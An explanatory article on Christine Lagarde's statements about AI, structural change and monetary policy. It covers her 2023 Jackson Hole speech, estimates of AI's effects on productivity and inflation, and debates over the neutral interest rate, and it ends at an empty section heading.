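# Christine Lagarde on artificial intelligence, structural change and monetary policy

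## The 2023 argument about structural change and the place of AI in it

Christine Lagarde has been President of the European Central Bank (ECB) since November 2019. The ECB sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro, and its task is to keep prices stable. Lagarde is a lawyer by training. She became France's finance minister in 2007 and ran the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 2011 to 2019, according to the biography in the Kansas City Fed's *Structural Shifts in the Global Economy* (2023). Since August 2023 she has argued that the economy may be entering an age of "shifts and breaks", in which past patterns are a less reliable guide for central banks. Artificial intelligence (AI) was initially a small part of that argument, but the ECB now names it separately as a force of structural change, meaning a lasting change in how the economy works rather than a passing upswing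 or downturn.

Lagarde's eight-year term was due to run until 31 October 2027, but the ECB announced on 29 October 2026 that she would leave on 7 February 2027. She told reporters that she wanted the freedom to speak on matters outside monetary policy (ABC News, *European Central Bank head resigns, allowing EU leaders to choose successor*, 2026). In late November the euro area governments agreed to recommend Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former governor of the Bank of Spain, as her successor. The formal appointment is due in December (Xinhua, *Eurozone countries agree to nominate Spain's Hernandez de Cos as next ECB*, 2026).

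### Some basic concepts

The ECB aims for inflation of 2% over the medium term, and its main instrument is the interest rate. When it raises rates, borrowing costs more and saving pays better, so households and firms spend less and sellers find it harder to raise prices. This takes time because firms finish the projects they have begun and many wages change only once a year. A decision made today therefore mostly affects inflation in later years, so the ECB has to base it on a forecast, which extends about three years ahead.

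The right interest rate decision depends on whether the economy faces a demand shock or a supply shock. A demand shock is an unexpected change in what people and firms want to buy. Potential output is what the economy can produce without pushing inflation up or down. If demand rises above it, production and inflation rise together, and higher interest rates lower both. A supply shock is an unexpected change in what the economy can produce. The loss of a gas supplier, for example, cuts production and raises prices, and higher interest rates then lower inflation only by cutting production further.

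A central bank may prefer to wait out a supply shock that will soon pass. It can safely do so if inflation expectations are anchored, meaning that the public still believes inflation will return to the target. Workers then have less reason to demand extra pay to cover a price rise they think is temporary.

Much of Lagarde's speech concerns how changes in relative prices turn into inflation. A relative price is the price of one good or service compared with others, while inflation is a rise in the general price level. Oil can become more expensive relative to haircuts without raising the general price level if haircuts become a little cheaper.

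### The Jackson Hole speech

Lagarde gave the speech on 25 August 2023 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium for central bankers and economists in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Euro area inflation was 5.3%, down from 10.6% the previous October, and the ECB had been raising rates for a year. At the 2022 symposium, Gita Gopinath, then second in command at the IMF, had already warned of larger supply shocks and less well-anchored expectations, as Axios' *The new Jackson Hole consensus* (2022) reported.

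In *Policymaking in an age of shifts and breaks* (2023), Lagarde began by explaining that central banks use past regularities to judge which shocks are likely, how those shocks will spread through the economy, and how policy can best respond. If the regularities fail, all three judgements become unreliable. Since interest rates affect the economy with a lag, the ECB cannot wait for the new environment to become clear before it acts.

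She said that shifts in work, energy and geopolitics might have this effect. Labour markets were historically tight. In some economies, not everyone who had left work had returned, and in the euro area employment was at a record while average hours had fallen. The pandemic had also sped up digitalisation and remote working. In energy, US shale producers were investing less and the OPEC+ countries kept missing their production targets, while governments pushed for renewables. Geopolitics was splitting the world economy into competing blocs. The number of trade restrictions had grown tenfold in a decade, though Lagarde granted that this had not yet led to de-globalisation.

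She then asked whether the shocks themselves would change. Before the pandemic, economists typically assumed that potential output grew steadily and that swings in private demand caused most fluctuations. Lagarde expected more shocks to come from the supply side, through a changing climate, less dependable energy, and production that moves home before domestic suppliers are ready. She cited ECB research in which real imports worldwide could fall by up to 30% if trade split along geopolitical lines. In a footnote she compared the new situation to the "real business cycle" theory of the late 1970s and 1980s, which attributed booms and slumps to productivity rather than demand.

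She also expected heavy investment in response. The energy transition alone would require around €600 billion a year in the EU until 2030, and meeting NATO's spending target would require about €60 billion more. Such spending continues whether the economy is strong or weak, which makes the state of the economy harder to judge. Early in 2023, for instance, euro area investment rose while output stagnated.

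Lagarde also asked whether shocks would spread through the economy differently, pointing to two changes in behaviour since the pandemic. In the years of low inflation, a firm whose costs rose often held its prices for fear of losing customers. When a large shock hits every firm at once, each can raise its prices on the assumption that its competitors will do the same. Lagarde described the common shock as an "implicit coordination mechanism". Workers, meanwhile, could use the tight labour market to recover the real wages they had lost to inflation. If firms then build those expected wage increases into their prices, the result is what she called "tit-for-tat" inflation, in which wages and prices push each other up and inflation outlasts the original shock.

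Lagarde argued that central banks should respond to structural change with clarity, flexibility and humility. Clarity meant holding to the ECB's 2% inflation target, so that monetary policy did not itself become a source of uncertainty. Flexibility meant considering the inflation forecast, underlying inflation and the strength of the effects of rate changes together, because neither models estimated on old data nor the latest figures were a sufficient basis for decisions on their own. Humility meant being open about the limits of forecasts, for example by explaining past errors and publishing scenario analysis (projections of the economy under several sets of assumptions).

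In the discussion after the speech, which the Kansas City Fed printed with it, Lagarde said that ECB staff had constantly needed to revise their projections, and that these always ended at 2% because the models are built to converge on the target. A group of governors led by the ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, and including Hernández de Cos, had reviewed the models.

Lagarde draws two conclusions in the speech, and the second requires stronger assumptions. Her case for robust policymaking requires only that nobody can tell whether the old regularities still hold. Her warning about more volatile and more persistent inflation requires that the shifts have changed the shocks or the way they spread, and that the change lasts.

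### Where AI comes in

Lagarde treated AI as part of the shift in work, alongside digitalisation and remote working, rather than as a fourth shift, and gave it three sentences. She said that generative AI, like earlier technological revolutions, was likely to destroy some jobs and create others. In his introduction to *Structural Shifts in the Global Economy* (2023), Joseph Gruber, the Kansas City Fed's research director, wrote that she had raised the possibility of AI disrupting many occupations, but he did not mention the new jobs. Lagarde did not estimate AI's effect on productivity or connect AI with the neutral interest rate, the real rate consistent with inflation at target and output at potential.

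She gave one piece of evidence for each side. For job losses, she cited an estimate that more than a quarter of jobs in advanced economies rely on skills that machines could easily take over. The estimate comes from the 2023 *Employment Outlook* of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The exact figure is 27%, and it covers all automation technologies, not only AI. A job counts as high-risk if it uses more than 25 of 100 skills and abilities that AI experts consider easy to automate, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The OECD (2023) placed most of the risk in low- and middle-skilled work such as construction, farming and fishing. High-skilled occupations were more exposed to recent progress in AI but at the least risk of automation. The 27% figure is therefore a measure of how much existing work machines might do, not a forecast of job losses, and it is of little use for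 judging the effects of generative AI in particular.

Lagarde countered this with an ECB working paper by Albanesi and colleagues, *New technologies and jobs in Europe* (2023), which found that in most European countries the occupations more exposed to AI had increased their share of employment over the previous decade. She took the finding to refute the idea that AI will *necessarily* reduce employment, a careful claim that the evidence is about strong enough to support. But that decade came almost entirely before ChatGPT, so the finding concerns an older kind of AI. It also concerns shares, and an occupation can gain share while total employment falls, though total employment in the euro area had not fallen.

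Other work from that summer had the same limits. Green (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, reviewed the studies, surveys and case studies available to the OECD and summed them up in the subtitle "No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)". The OECD's survey of 5,300 workers in finance and manufacturing, in which three in five feared losing their job to AI within ten years, also predates ChatGPT.

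### Three routes from digitalisation to prices

Lagarde's 2023 remarks on digitalisation include three ways it could affect prices. AI could plausibly work through each of them, though she did not set out a theory of AI and inflation that year.

One route lowers inflationary pressure by making the supply of labour more elastic. Remote work lets people take jobs they could not otherwise have taken, and digital tools can lower the barriers to entering an occupation. Lagarde also noted that firms could buy more services from emerging markets. When labour supply is more elastic, a small rise in pay attracts many more workers, so a burst of demand raises wages and prices by less.

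Investment has the opposite effect, at least at first, because firms buy equipment and hire builders before the new capacity produces anything, so demand rises before supply. Lagarde cited a forecast that global spending on digital transformation would more than double by 2026, and she counted it as part of a coming wave of investment that would depend little on the business cycle. Digital spending fits that description a little less well than other investment does. She expected the wave to be insensitive to the cycle partly because governments would be central to it, which is truer of defence and power grids than of software. Private firms that borrow to digitalise may well respond to interest rates.

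The remaining route is the movement of workers and capital from shrinking sectors to growing ones. Relative prices have to change for this to happen, because higher prices and wages draw resources into a growing sector. In a footnote, Lagarde named AI and digitalisation as causes of such movement, alongside the transition to net zero emissions. But employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, so costs in a shrinking sector stay up, which keeps its prices up too. Lagarde credited this idea to Olivera's 1964 work on inflation in Latin America and to a 2021 Jackson Hole paper by Guerrieri and colleagues.

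To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an economy has two sectors of equal size, and the growing sector's prices must rise by 4% relative to the shrinking sector's.

| | Growing sector | Shrinking sector | Average price level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prices can move | +2% | −2% | 0% |
| The shrinking sector can manage only half its cut | +3% | −1% | +1% |
| The shrinking sector cannot cut at all | +4% | 0% | +2% |

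The change in relative prices is the same in every row, and only the general price level differs. It rises in the bottom row because the whole adjustment has to come from price increases. The central bank could prevent this rise by holding down the growing sector's prices, but that would block the signal that moves workers to where they are needed.

The 2% in the last row is a one-time rise in the price level. Inflation falls back afterwards unless more reallocation follows or workers across the economy demand 2% higher wages to compensate. This is why Lagarde stressed keeping expectations anchored while relative prices change. The mechanism also fits some technologies better than others. If AI reduces employment in a sector by making its work cheaper to do, costs there fall without any wage falling, and prices can fall too. Lagarde did not weigh these forces against one another in the speech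 or say whether digitalisation would raise or lower inflation overall.

### Whether the changes last

The weakest premise in the argument is that the changes will last. Lagarde said it was not yet clear whether the shifts were permanent, and she could not rule out that the new behaviour of firms and workers was temporary. Some euro area firms were already changing their prices less often, and labour markets might loosen as the economy slowed. The Reuters article *Global economic transformation risks fuelling inflation* (Koranyi, 2023) reported both her warning and the possibility that the changes would fade.

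Economists at the symposium mostly accepted the diagnosis of uncertainty. Kristin Forbes of MIT, a former policymaker at the Bank of England, said that model errors were larger than they used to be and that central banks needed to be ready to move in either direction, according to Axios' *In Jackson Hole, central bankers see old economic models failing*. Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of navigating by the stars "under cloudy skies". Don Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, thought the job of central banks was becoming "different, leaning towards harder", in Brookings' *Don Kohn's reflections on Jackson Hole 2023* (2023). These remarks support the speech's modest conclusion about robust policymaking, but they don't show that the changes would last.

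There was more dissent over the direction of the shifts. Lincoln Daily News' *Post-pandemic, world facing gloomy stew of debt, trade wars and poor* (2023) reported that the White House economist Jared Bernstein doubted that current policies meant less trade. IBJ's *Global inflation pressures could become harder to manage in coming years* pointed to China's weakening growth, which would hold down the price of oil and minerals. Kohn found no consensus on how much AI would raise productivity or when. Some participants expected a long delay, as with electricity in the early twentieth century. The people who questioned Lagarde after her speech asked about climate models, the war in Ukraine, the 2% target and the speed of disinflation, but not about AI.

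Price-setting has since largely returned to normal. Gautier, Conflitti and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Price Stickiness in the Euro Area During an Inflation Surge*, examined around 190 million price records from nine euro area countries, excluding energy. Before 2020, sellers changed about 8% of their prices each month. That share averaged 12% in 2022, peaked at nearly 16% in January 2023, and was close to its old level by the end of 2024. Lagarde had also said that firms were changing prices by substantial amounts. Gautier and colleagues found that the size of a typical increase hardly changed, but that increases made up 82% of price changes in 2022, up from two-thirds before.

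This is evidence against a lasting break, but it does not refute Lagarde's concern. The same data show that firms become more likely to change a price the further it has drifted from the level they would choose. Large shocks therefore make firms reprice more often, and should do so again when they return. Gautier and colleagues estimated that this more frequent repricing added up to one percentage point to inflation at the peak. Lagarde's claim was that firms might pass on their costs more consistently if shocks became larger and more common.

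The evidence on the labour market is less direct. In services, where wages are a large part of costs, prices were still changing more often than usual in 2024, after other sectors had returned to normal. Gautier and colleagues link this to lingering wage pressure. But euro area inflation was back at 2% in December 2025 (Cingari, 2026), so workers' catch-up pay demands had at most slowed its fall.

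Another energy shock followed, and by late October 2026 inflation was at 3.8%, driven by oil prices after the war between the United States and Iran, according to ABC News. So Lagarde's expectation of more frequent supply shocks has held up better than her suspicion that firms and workers had changed permanently. AI is separate from both. The pricing habits and labour shortages of 2022 grew out of the pandemic and could fade with it, whereas a technology that firms have built into their work is unlikely to go away. AI is therefore more likely to bring lasting change than most of what Lagarde listed in 2023, although she had almost no data then on what generative AI would do.

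## How AI could affect inflation and potential growth

By 2025 Lagarde was giving whole speeches on AI. In *The transformative power of AI* (2025), her welcome address at an ECB conference in April, she said that even people who foresee the direction of a technology rarely get the timing or size of its effects right.

She went further in Bratislava on 24 November, in another speech titled *The transformative power of AI* (2025). She granted that AI had barely shown up in economic statistics, and that electricity had taken about thirty years to do so. But she thought AI could be quicker, for two reasons. It runs on devices people already own and responds to ordinary language, so it can spread before all the new data centres are ready. It can also speed up research. Scientists worked out about 200,000 protein structures in fifty years, and AI then predicted more than 200 million in about one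 year. She concluded that AI might raise the growth rate of productivity as well as its level.

The distinction matters for potential growth, the rate at which potential output increases. If AI makes the economy 5% more productive and does nothing else, potential growth rises while the technology spreads and then returns to its old rate. If AI keeps making research faster, potential growth stays higher. The protein example is more direct evidence of faster discovery than of faster growth, because firms still have to turn discoveries into products. In Bratislava, Lagarde did not mention inflation.

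On 26 February 2026, Markus Ferber, a member of the European Parliament, asked Lagarde about the view that AI could lower inflation permanently and allow lower interest rates. He attributed it to someone who would soon be responsible for monetary stability in the United States, almost certainly Kevin Warsh, then President Trump's choice to lead the Federal Reserve. According to the European Parliament's transcript, *Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank* (2026), she replied that AI was attracting massive investment and that the data so far showed it raising productivity, including in Europe and in smaller firms. She saw no wave of layoffs yet. She did not say what this meant for inflation or interest rates.

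Lagarde told Parliament on 28 September that AI could help reduce inflationary pressure in the long run by raising productivity and lowering production costs (RTP, *Lagarde vê na IA potencial para reduzir pressões inflacionistas a longo prazo*, 2026). She added that the effect would depend on how widely the European economy adopts AI, and that there was still work to do on adoption (Gestión, *Banco Central Europeo*, 2026). When she spoke, the ECB was raising rates in response to an energy shock, and inflation had been 3.2% in August (Observador, *Lagarde*, 2026).

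### From productivity to prices

The link Lagarde described between productivity and prices runs largely through unit labour costs, the wages firms pay for each unit they produce. The growth rate of these costs is roughly wage growth minus productivity growth.

In February Lagarde told Parliament that the ECB expected wage growth to settle at around 3%. If productivity grows by 1% a year, unit labour costs rise by 2%, which fits an inflation target of 2%. If AI lifts productivity growth to 1.5%, those costs rise by only 1.5%, and firms can raise their prices more slowly without earning less.

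This works only if wages do not respond. If workers use the higher productivity to win 3.5% raises, unit labour costs again rise by 2%, leaving workers better off but the pressure on prices unchanged. Firms may also keep the savings as profit, particularly where they face little competition.

Lagarde's phrase "in the long run" needs some care, because over decades real wages tend to follow productivity, and inflation depends mainly on what the central bank aims for and does. The relief from unit labour costs comes in the years when productivity has already risen but pay has not yet caught up.

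### How large the productivity gain might be

The published estimates use different measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, which rises when workers get more equipment or use it better. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that remains after deducting the contributions of extra labour and capital. A technology that brings new investment will therefore usually add more to labour productivity than to TFP.

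Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, surveyed the main estimates in a March 2026 speech, *AI and the euro area economy*. The estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) is at the low end. He multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will take on by how much it will save there. A saving of 15% on 5% of all work, for instance, would raise TFP by only 0.75%. He finds that the total gain over ten years is unlikely to exceed 0.66%. Aghion and Bunel (2024) made the same kind of calculation with assumptions from other studies and got a median of 0.68 percentage points *a year*, about ten times as much.

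Aghion and Bunel also estimated the gain from historical parallels, and Lagarde quoted these figures in Bratislava. Annual productivity growth would be about 1.3 percentage points higher if AI resembles electricity in the 1920s, and about 0.8 points higher if it resembles the American digital boom of the late 1990s. Lagarde called 0.8 a "lower bound", but it is only the lower of the two historical estimates, and the same paper's task-based median estimate is below it.

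Goldman Sachs and McKinsey published larger estimates in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Estimates by the OECD (2025) and Antonin Bergaud (2024), who looked at the euro area, were lower. Lane added scenarios by ECB staff, who assumed that AI makes the tasks exposed to it 40% more productive and that these tasks account for 40% to 60% of GDP. They varied the speed of adoption.

| Estimate | What it measures | Extra growth per year (percentage points) |
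|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP over ten years | at most 0.07 |
| ECB staff, slow adoption | Euro area TFP over ten years | about 0.2 |
| Bergaud | Euro area productivity | 0.29 |
| ECB staff, fast adoption | Euro area TFP over ten years | 0.3–0.4 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | TFP | 0.68 (median) |
| OECD | Labour productivity over ten years in countries with high exposure and wide adoption | 0.4–1.3 |
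| Aghion and Bunel, from history | Productivity | 0.8–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | Labour productivity over ten years | about 1.5 |
| McKinsey | Productivity until 2040, including other automation | up to 3.4 |

The staff figures add up to roughly 2% over ten years with slow adoption and 3% to 4% with fast adoption. These totals are three to six times Acemoglu's, but at most half of what either of Lagarde's historical parallels would give.

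In the slow scenario, 40% of employees use AI after ten years. The ECB's consumer survey found that 40% already used it at work in 2025, up from 26% a year earlier. The share of employees using AI has therefore already reached the scenario's ten-year level, and the scenario remains plausible only because most use is limited. In the ECB's survey of 5,000 firms, two-thirds said that their employees used AI, but only 7% of firms used it significantly. Past technologies raised productivity across the economy mainly after firms had reorganised around them, and the costs of reorganising can lower measured productivity at first.

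The assumed gain of 40% per task is also uncertain. In one experiment that Lane cites, ChatGPT cut the time people spent on professional writing tasks by 40%. In another study, customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) found that adopting AI raised the productivity of whole firms in the EU by 4%, with no loss of employment. But these studies mostly concern AI that helps a person with a task, whereas newer systems can carry out long tasks on their own. Lane mentions such agents, but the scenarios don't account for them separately.

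The scenarios also leave out faster research, so they do not test Lagarde's claim about the growth rate of productivity. Studies that include it find much larger gains. Lane's main reservation about these studies is that a few tasks that are hard to automate could hold back everything that depends on them. He expects the debate over the long-run effect to continue for a long time.

If the scenarios are about right, AI would directly reduce inflation only slightly. Even if adoption were fast and wages did not respond, annual growth in unit labour costs would be only about 0.4 percentage points lower. Inflation in August 2026 was 1.2 percentage points above the target.

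### Why AI could raise inflation first

Like the digital investment that Lagarde discussed in 2023, spending on chips and data centres adds to demand before it adds to supply. Data centres also raise demand for electricity, which pushes up energy prices until supply catches up. Lane cites ECB research on an extreme case in which gas-fired power meets all the electricity demand of AI data centres. In that case, European gas prices could rise by around 9% by 2026, with the data centres accounting for only about 2 percentage points of the increase.

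People may also spend more because they expect AI to make them richer. The effect of a productivity gain on inflation therefore depends partly on whether people expect it. In a hypothetical example, an economy could produce 100 this year without AI. AI raises this to 101 now and to 104 within a few years, and the central bank leaves interest rates unchanged.

| What households and firms expect | Potential output this year | Spending this year | Pressure on inflation |
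|---|---|---|---|
| No gain, so they spend as before | 101 | 100 | Down |
| Only the gain that has already arrived | 101 | 101 | None |
| The whole gain, and they start spending it now | 101 | 103 | Up |

If the gain is a surprise, firms can produce more than they can sell at current prices, so some cut prices. If everyone expects it, households save less and firms expand in anticipation of higher sales, so spending exceeds what the economy can produce at that point. The pressure on prices ends once potential output and spending both reach 104.

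In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found this pattern in a model with many industries. If people did not anticipate the gains from AI, it lowered inflation at first, and demand later raised inflation moderately. If they did anticipate the gains, inflation rose immediately.

Lane takes up the same question in *AI and monetary policy* (2026), a speech that a colleague delivered for him in Rome in July. He thinks it "hardly realistic" that people know in advance how large and lasting the gains will be. They are more likely to learn gradually and adjust their spending slowly, partly out of habit and partly because they do not know whether their own incomes will rise. The early inflationary effect would then be much weaker. In the ECB's consumer survey, about 43% of workers expected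 new technology to help their productivity or job prospects, 34% expected no effect and 23% expected harm. This fits Lane's view fairly well, as it does not suggest that workers are about to spend more in anticipation of future gains. Firms that build data centres, however, are already spending in anticipation of theirs.

The effect on inflation also depends on who receives the gains. If AI makes workers more productive and they have the bargaining power to share in the gains, wages and consumption rise. If the gains go to the owners of capital instead, inequality increases. Wealthier people save more of their income, so demand grows less and inflation stays lower. Unit labour costs add to this effect, because firms lose the cost savings when wages rise with productivity. AI may therefore hold down inflation most when workers gain little. Lane presents this as one of several possibilities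 and does not predict it.

AI's effect on the euro area depends heavily on where the investment takes place. Digital investment made up about 13% of total investment in the euro area in 2025, against 27% in the United States. If AI production stays concentrated in the United States and China, Europe will get less of the investment boom but still pay more for commodities and for goods that AI producers also need. If European firms adopt AI widely and have to build some of the capacity at home, demand in the euro area will rise more. The adoption that Lagarde wants would therefore do more to relieve inflationary pressure in the long run, but could also add to it in the meantime.

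### The disagreement at Sintra

Central bankers discussed this timing problem at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, which ended on 1 July 2026. According to the forum's programme (ECB, 2026), Lagarde sat on a panel with Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England, Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada and Warsh, who by then chaired the Federal Reserve.

Before he took office, Warsh argued that AI could do much to lower inflation, as Schmedders (2026) recalled in *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*. Others at the Fed disagreed. According to GlobeSt's *Debate Over AI Growth Pits Fed Exec Against Trump's Pick for Chair* (2026), one official argued in February that the AI boom would probably not justify rate cuts and that productivity gains could even raise the neutral interest rate.

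At the central bankers' meeting in Sintra, Warsh called the AI revolution the "biggest time of consequence" for their economies in his lifetime (The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026)), but he also said inflation was still too high. The Next Web's *AI's hopes and fears take over the world's big central-bank gathering* (2026) reported that most of the policymakers there agreed it would be risky to cut rates in anticipation of productivity gains that had not yet arrived. The major AI firms had committed roughly $300 billion to capital spending in 2025, it reported, but American output per hour had risen by about 2.2%, which looked more like a recovery from a weak patch than a leap.

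Few people at the forum seem to have doubted that AI could eventually hold prices down. The dispute was mostly about when the gains will come and whether central banks should act before then. Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, warned instead that AI might underdeliver and threaten financial stability.

Lagarde's reported answer addressed Europe's position, not prices. She acknowledged that Europe was behind in AI investment and frontier companies, and said Europe and the United States were "sort of hostage to each other" in making progress. Her September statement brought her close to Warsh's earlier view of the long-run direction, but she said the outcome depended on AI adoption.

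### Fragmented markets and the speed of adoption

When Lagarde told Parliament in February that Europe was not lagging, she was talking about the benefits of using AI. Her remarks in Sintra, which seem to contradict this, were about investing in AI and building the leading models. She had made a similar distinction in Bratislava, where she argued that Europe should concentrate on using AI across its many industries instead of trying to outbuild the leaders. Lane is less confident about Europe's use of AI. Lagarde said in Bratislava that European firms were adopting generative AI on a similar scale to American ones, whereas Lane said in March that the rate of deployment was significantly lower in Europe.

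Lagarde argues that AI is spreading slowly through Europe's economy mainly because of the barriers that keep firms from growing. She made this case to business leaders in Geneva on 19 August 2026, in a speech covered in *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (Vasques and Bertuzzi, 2026). Europe has about 6% of the world's population and as many as 15% of its researchers, she said, so it has the knowledge but lacks scale. A company expanding across the EU has to deal with different national laws, which takes time and money. It also depends largely on bank loans, because capital markets remain small and national. She therefore called for more integrated capital markets and for EU Inc., a proposed company form valid across the Union.

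The argument about finance is strongest for young firms that develop AI. Their main assets are software and ideas, which banks find hard to accept as collateral, and their profits are distant and uncertain. Lane reports that nearly 30% of European start-ups that reached a value of over $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved abroad, mostly to the United States.

The evidence is more mixed for the much larger number of firms that only use AI. In the ECB's survey, almost 90% of firms with at least 250 employees had staff who used AI, compared with 60% of firms with fewer than ten, which suggests that size helps. But small and large firms were about equally likely to use it significantly. Firms that used AI little or not at all mentioned a lack of skills, ethical concerns and incompatible systems. Integrated capital markets would not solve these problems directly, though a firm that has been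 able to grow can more easily pay for training and new systems.

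## How AI could affect the neutral interest rate

Even if AI lowers inflation, the ECB may not be able to lower interest rates, because the right level for its rate also depends on the neutral interest rate, which AI could raise at the same time. Lagarde has been reluctant to say whether AI will raise the neutral rate. Lane set out the arguments in his July 2026 speech and came to no firm answer either.

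### What the neutral rate is

The neutral interest rate, or r*, is the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) at which output is at its potential and inflation is at target. Lane defines it as the real rate that equates desired saving with desired investment, which amounts to the same thing. If firms want to invest exactly as much as households save when the economy is at potential, their investment replaces the spending households forgo, and total spending is just enough to buy everything the economy can produce.

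Nobody sets r* or can observe it. The ECB sets its policy rate, the interest it pays banks on their deposits. This was 2% at the end of 2025, and the ECB raised it to 2.25% in June 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Lagarde comments at ECB press conference* (2026). Market rates are what firms, households and governments pay to borrow, and they include compensation for risk and for long maturities. In October 2025 firms paid 3.5% on bank loans and households paid 3.3% on new mortgages, according to Lagarde and de Guindos's *Press conference* (2025). On 18 December, the day of that press conference, the German government could borrow for ten years at 2.85%, as Cingari's *ECB's Lagarde* (2025) reported.

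Market rates can rise even if r* does not. In October 2026 Lane said that AI investment was tightening financing conditions, according to Bentzien's *EZB/Lane* (2026). If lenders ask for higher premiums because AI companies are borrowing so much, other borrowers pay more at the same policy rate. The ECB then needs a lower policy rate to keep the economy in balance.

The same policy rate can restrain the economy or stimulate it, depending on the neutral real interest rate, r*. With a policy rate of 2.25% and expected inflation of 2%, the real policy rate is 0.25%. If r* is −0.5%, borrowing is too expensive for spending to keep up with potential output, and inflation tends to fall. If r* is 1%, that policy rate encourages more spending than the economy can satisfy, and the ECB would have to raise it to 3% to stop stimulating the economy.

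The neutral rate also affects how much the ECB can cut its rate in a recession, because it cannot go far below zero before savers switch to cash. In *A strategic view on the economic and inflation environment in the euro*, a staff paper for the 2025 strategy assessment, Nickel, Kilponen and colleagues cite model exercises that put the probability of hitting this limit at 30% if the neutral rate is 0% and 19% if it is 1%. So if AI raised the neutral rate, the ECB would have more room to cut.

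### Lagarde's answers

At the December 2025 press conference, a journalist asked why growth had again beaten the ECB's forecasts and whether the AI boom was part of the reason. Lagarde replied that investment had been the main surprise. Companies of all sizes were investing more, which she attributed largely to AI, citing the ECB's data and surveys. The money was going into computing capacity, telecommunications and intangible assets more than into physical ones. She wanted to wait for more data before deciding whether the change would last.

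Another journalist pointed out that Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, had said the neutral rate (r*) might rise as a result. Lagarde said she would not "agonise" over the question. Large productivity gains from AI would affect r*, she said, but so would many other factors. She thought r* could be identified only in completely stable circumstances, and there were too many shocks for that. The Governing Council had not debated it.

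She gave much the same answer after the June 2026 rate increase. She said policymakers had not discussed the neutral rate or its range, which was difficult to assess precisely given the uncertainty, according to Newsquawk's *ECB President Lagarde (Q&A) says policymakers did not discuss the neutral rate* (2026). She had been more specific in early 2025, when she gave a narrow range with a midpoint of 2%, The Edge Singapore reported.

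Lagarde's caution about AI's effect on r* is easier to defend for the long run than for the short run. The investment boom she described would by itself raise r* while it lasts, because more investment at a given interest rate increases demand for savings. She did not draw that conclusion, and other forces could have offset the effect. Whether r* stays higher after the boom depends mostly on how AI affects growth.

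### Faster growth and a higher rate

Economists usually connect growth and r* with a simple relation from the theory of saving:

r* = ρ + γ × g

Here g is the expected growth of consumption per person. Rho (ρ) measures impatience, the extra return people want for consuming later when they do not expect to get richer. The multiplier γ (gamma) measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. People who expect to be richer want to spend some of that future income now. The economy does not yet produce enough goods for all of them to do this, so the interest rate has to rise until they are willing to wait.

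Lane applies this to both a one-time gain in productivity and permanently faster growth through better innovation. The one-time gain follows an S-curve because adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The table illustrates both cases with invented numbers, assuming that ρ is 0.5%, γ is 1 and consumption grows as fast as productivity.

| Stage | Growth if adoption levels off | r* | Growth if innovation speeds up | r* |
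|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Early adoption | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Rapid adoption | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| After adoption | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The two cases are identical until the last row, so a central bank could measure growth perfectly during the boom and still not know whether r* would come back down.

The size of the change in r* depends on γ. The ECB staff's productivity scenarios imply extra growth of about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year. With γ at 1, r* would be higher by the same amount for as long as the extra growth continued. If γ were 2, every change in r* would be twice as large.

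The historical evidence for such relations is weaker than the formula suggests. Nickel and colleagues describe one comparison of countries that found the expected effects of life expectancy, population growth and government debt on r*, and another that found little role for the usual drivers of saving and investment. These drivers change slowly and tend to move together across countries, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The formula is probably a better guide to the direction of AI's effect on r* than to its size.

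### Reasons it could fall

The formula also assumes that people have a fairly clear idea of their future income. Someone who thinks they might lose their job to AI has a reason to save more, even if the economy is about to grow faster. Lane expects r* to rise less if people are more uncertain about how large the gains will be and who will get them. He adds that firms may also save as a precaution if they are unsure of getting finance for AI investment.

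The distribution of income also matters. If owners of capital receive most of the gains from AI, their higher saving would hold down r* as well as inflation. Nickel and colleagues list rising inequality among the explanations in earlier research for the long decline in r*.

Lane also describes work by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero in which the neutral rate first rises and then falls. Optimism about AI makes AI investment easier to finance, and investment surges while interest rates are high. Later, capital is abundant and much of the income goes to people who save it, so rates fall sharply. The boom depends on confidence and can end in a crash if that confidence is lost.

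The neutral rate might fall in Europe even if AI raises it elsewhere. In Lane's scenario, AI production stays concentrated in the United States, China adopts AI faster than Europe, and European investors move money to both countries. European firms can still become more productive by licensing foreign AI, and European shareholders can earn a share of the profits.

As an invented example, suppose Europe can produce 100 and spends 78 on consumption and 22 on investment, with exports equal to imports. Licensed AI raises potential output to 103, and investments abroad bring in another 1 of income. Europeans now consume 81, but investment at home falls to 19 because the best projects are elsewhere. Spending on European output is still 100, which is 3 short of potential. The interest rate has to fall to close the gap, even though Europeans have become richer.

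There are two reasons to doubt that the neutral rate would rise much more in America than in Europe. European savers who can earn more in America have little reason to lend at home for much less, so a higher American neutral rate should raise Europe's too. A large difference could last only if investors had some other reason to hold European assets, such as an expected rise in the euro. Nickel and colleagues also note that the forces behind the neutral rate move closely together across countries.

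The other reason is that European investment was not falling. According to Lagarde's December 2025 account, AI was raising investment in the euro area. Lane points out that euro area investors hold many US technology shares and that Europe imports a lot of American intellectual property, both of which fit his scenario. But the scenario is a possibility for later, and Lane calls the net effect on r* "uncertain".

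### What the ECB's estimates show

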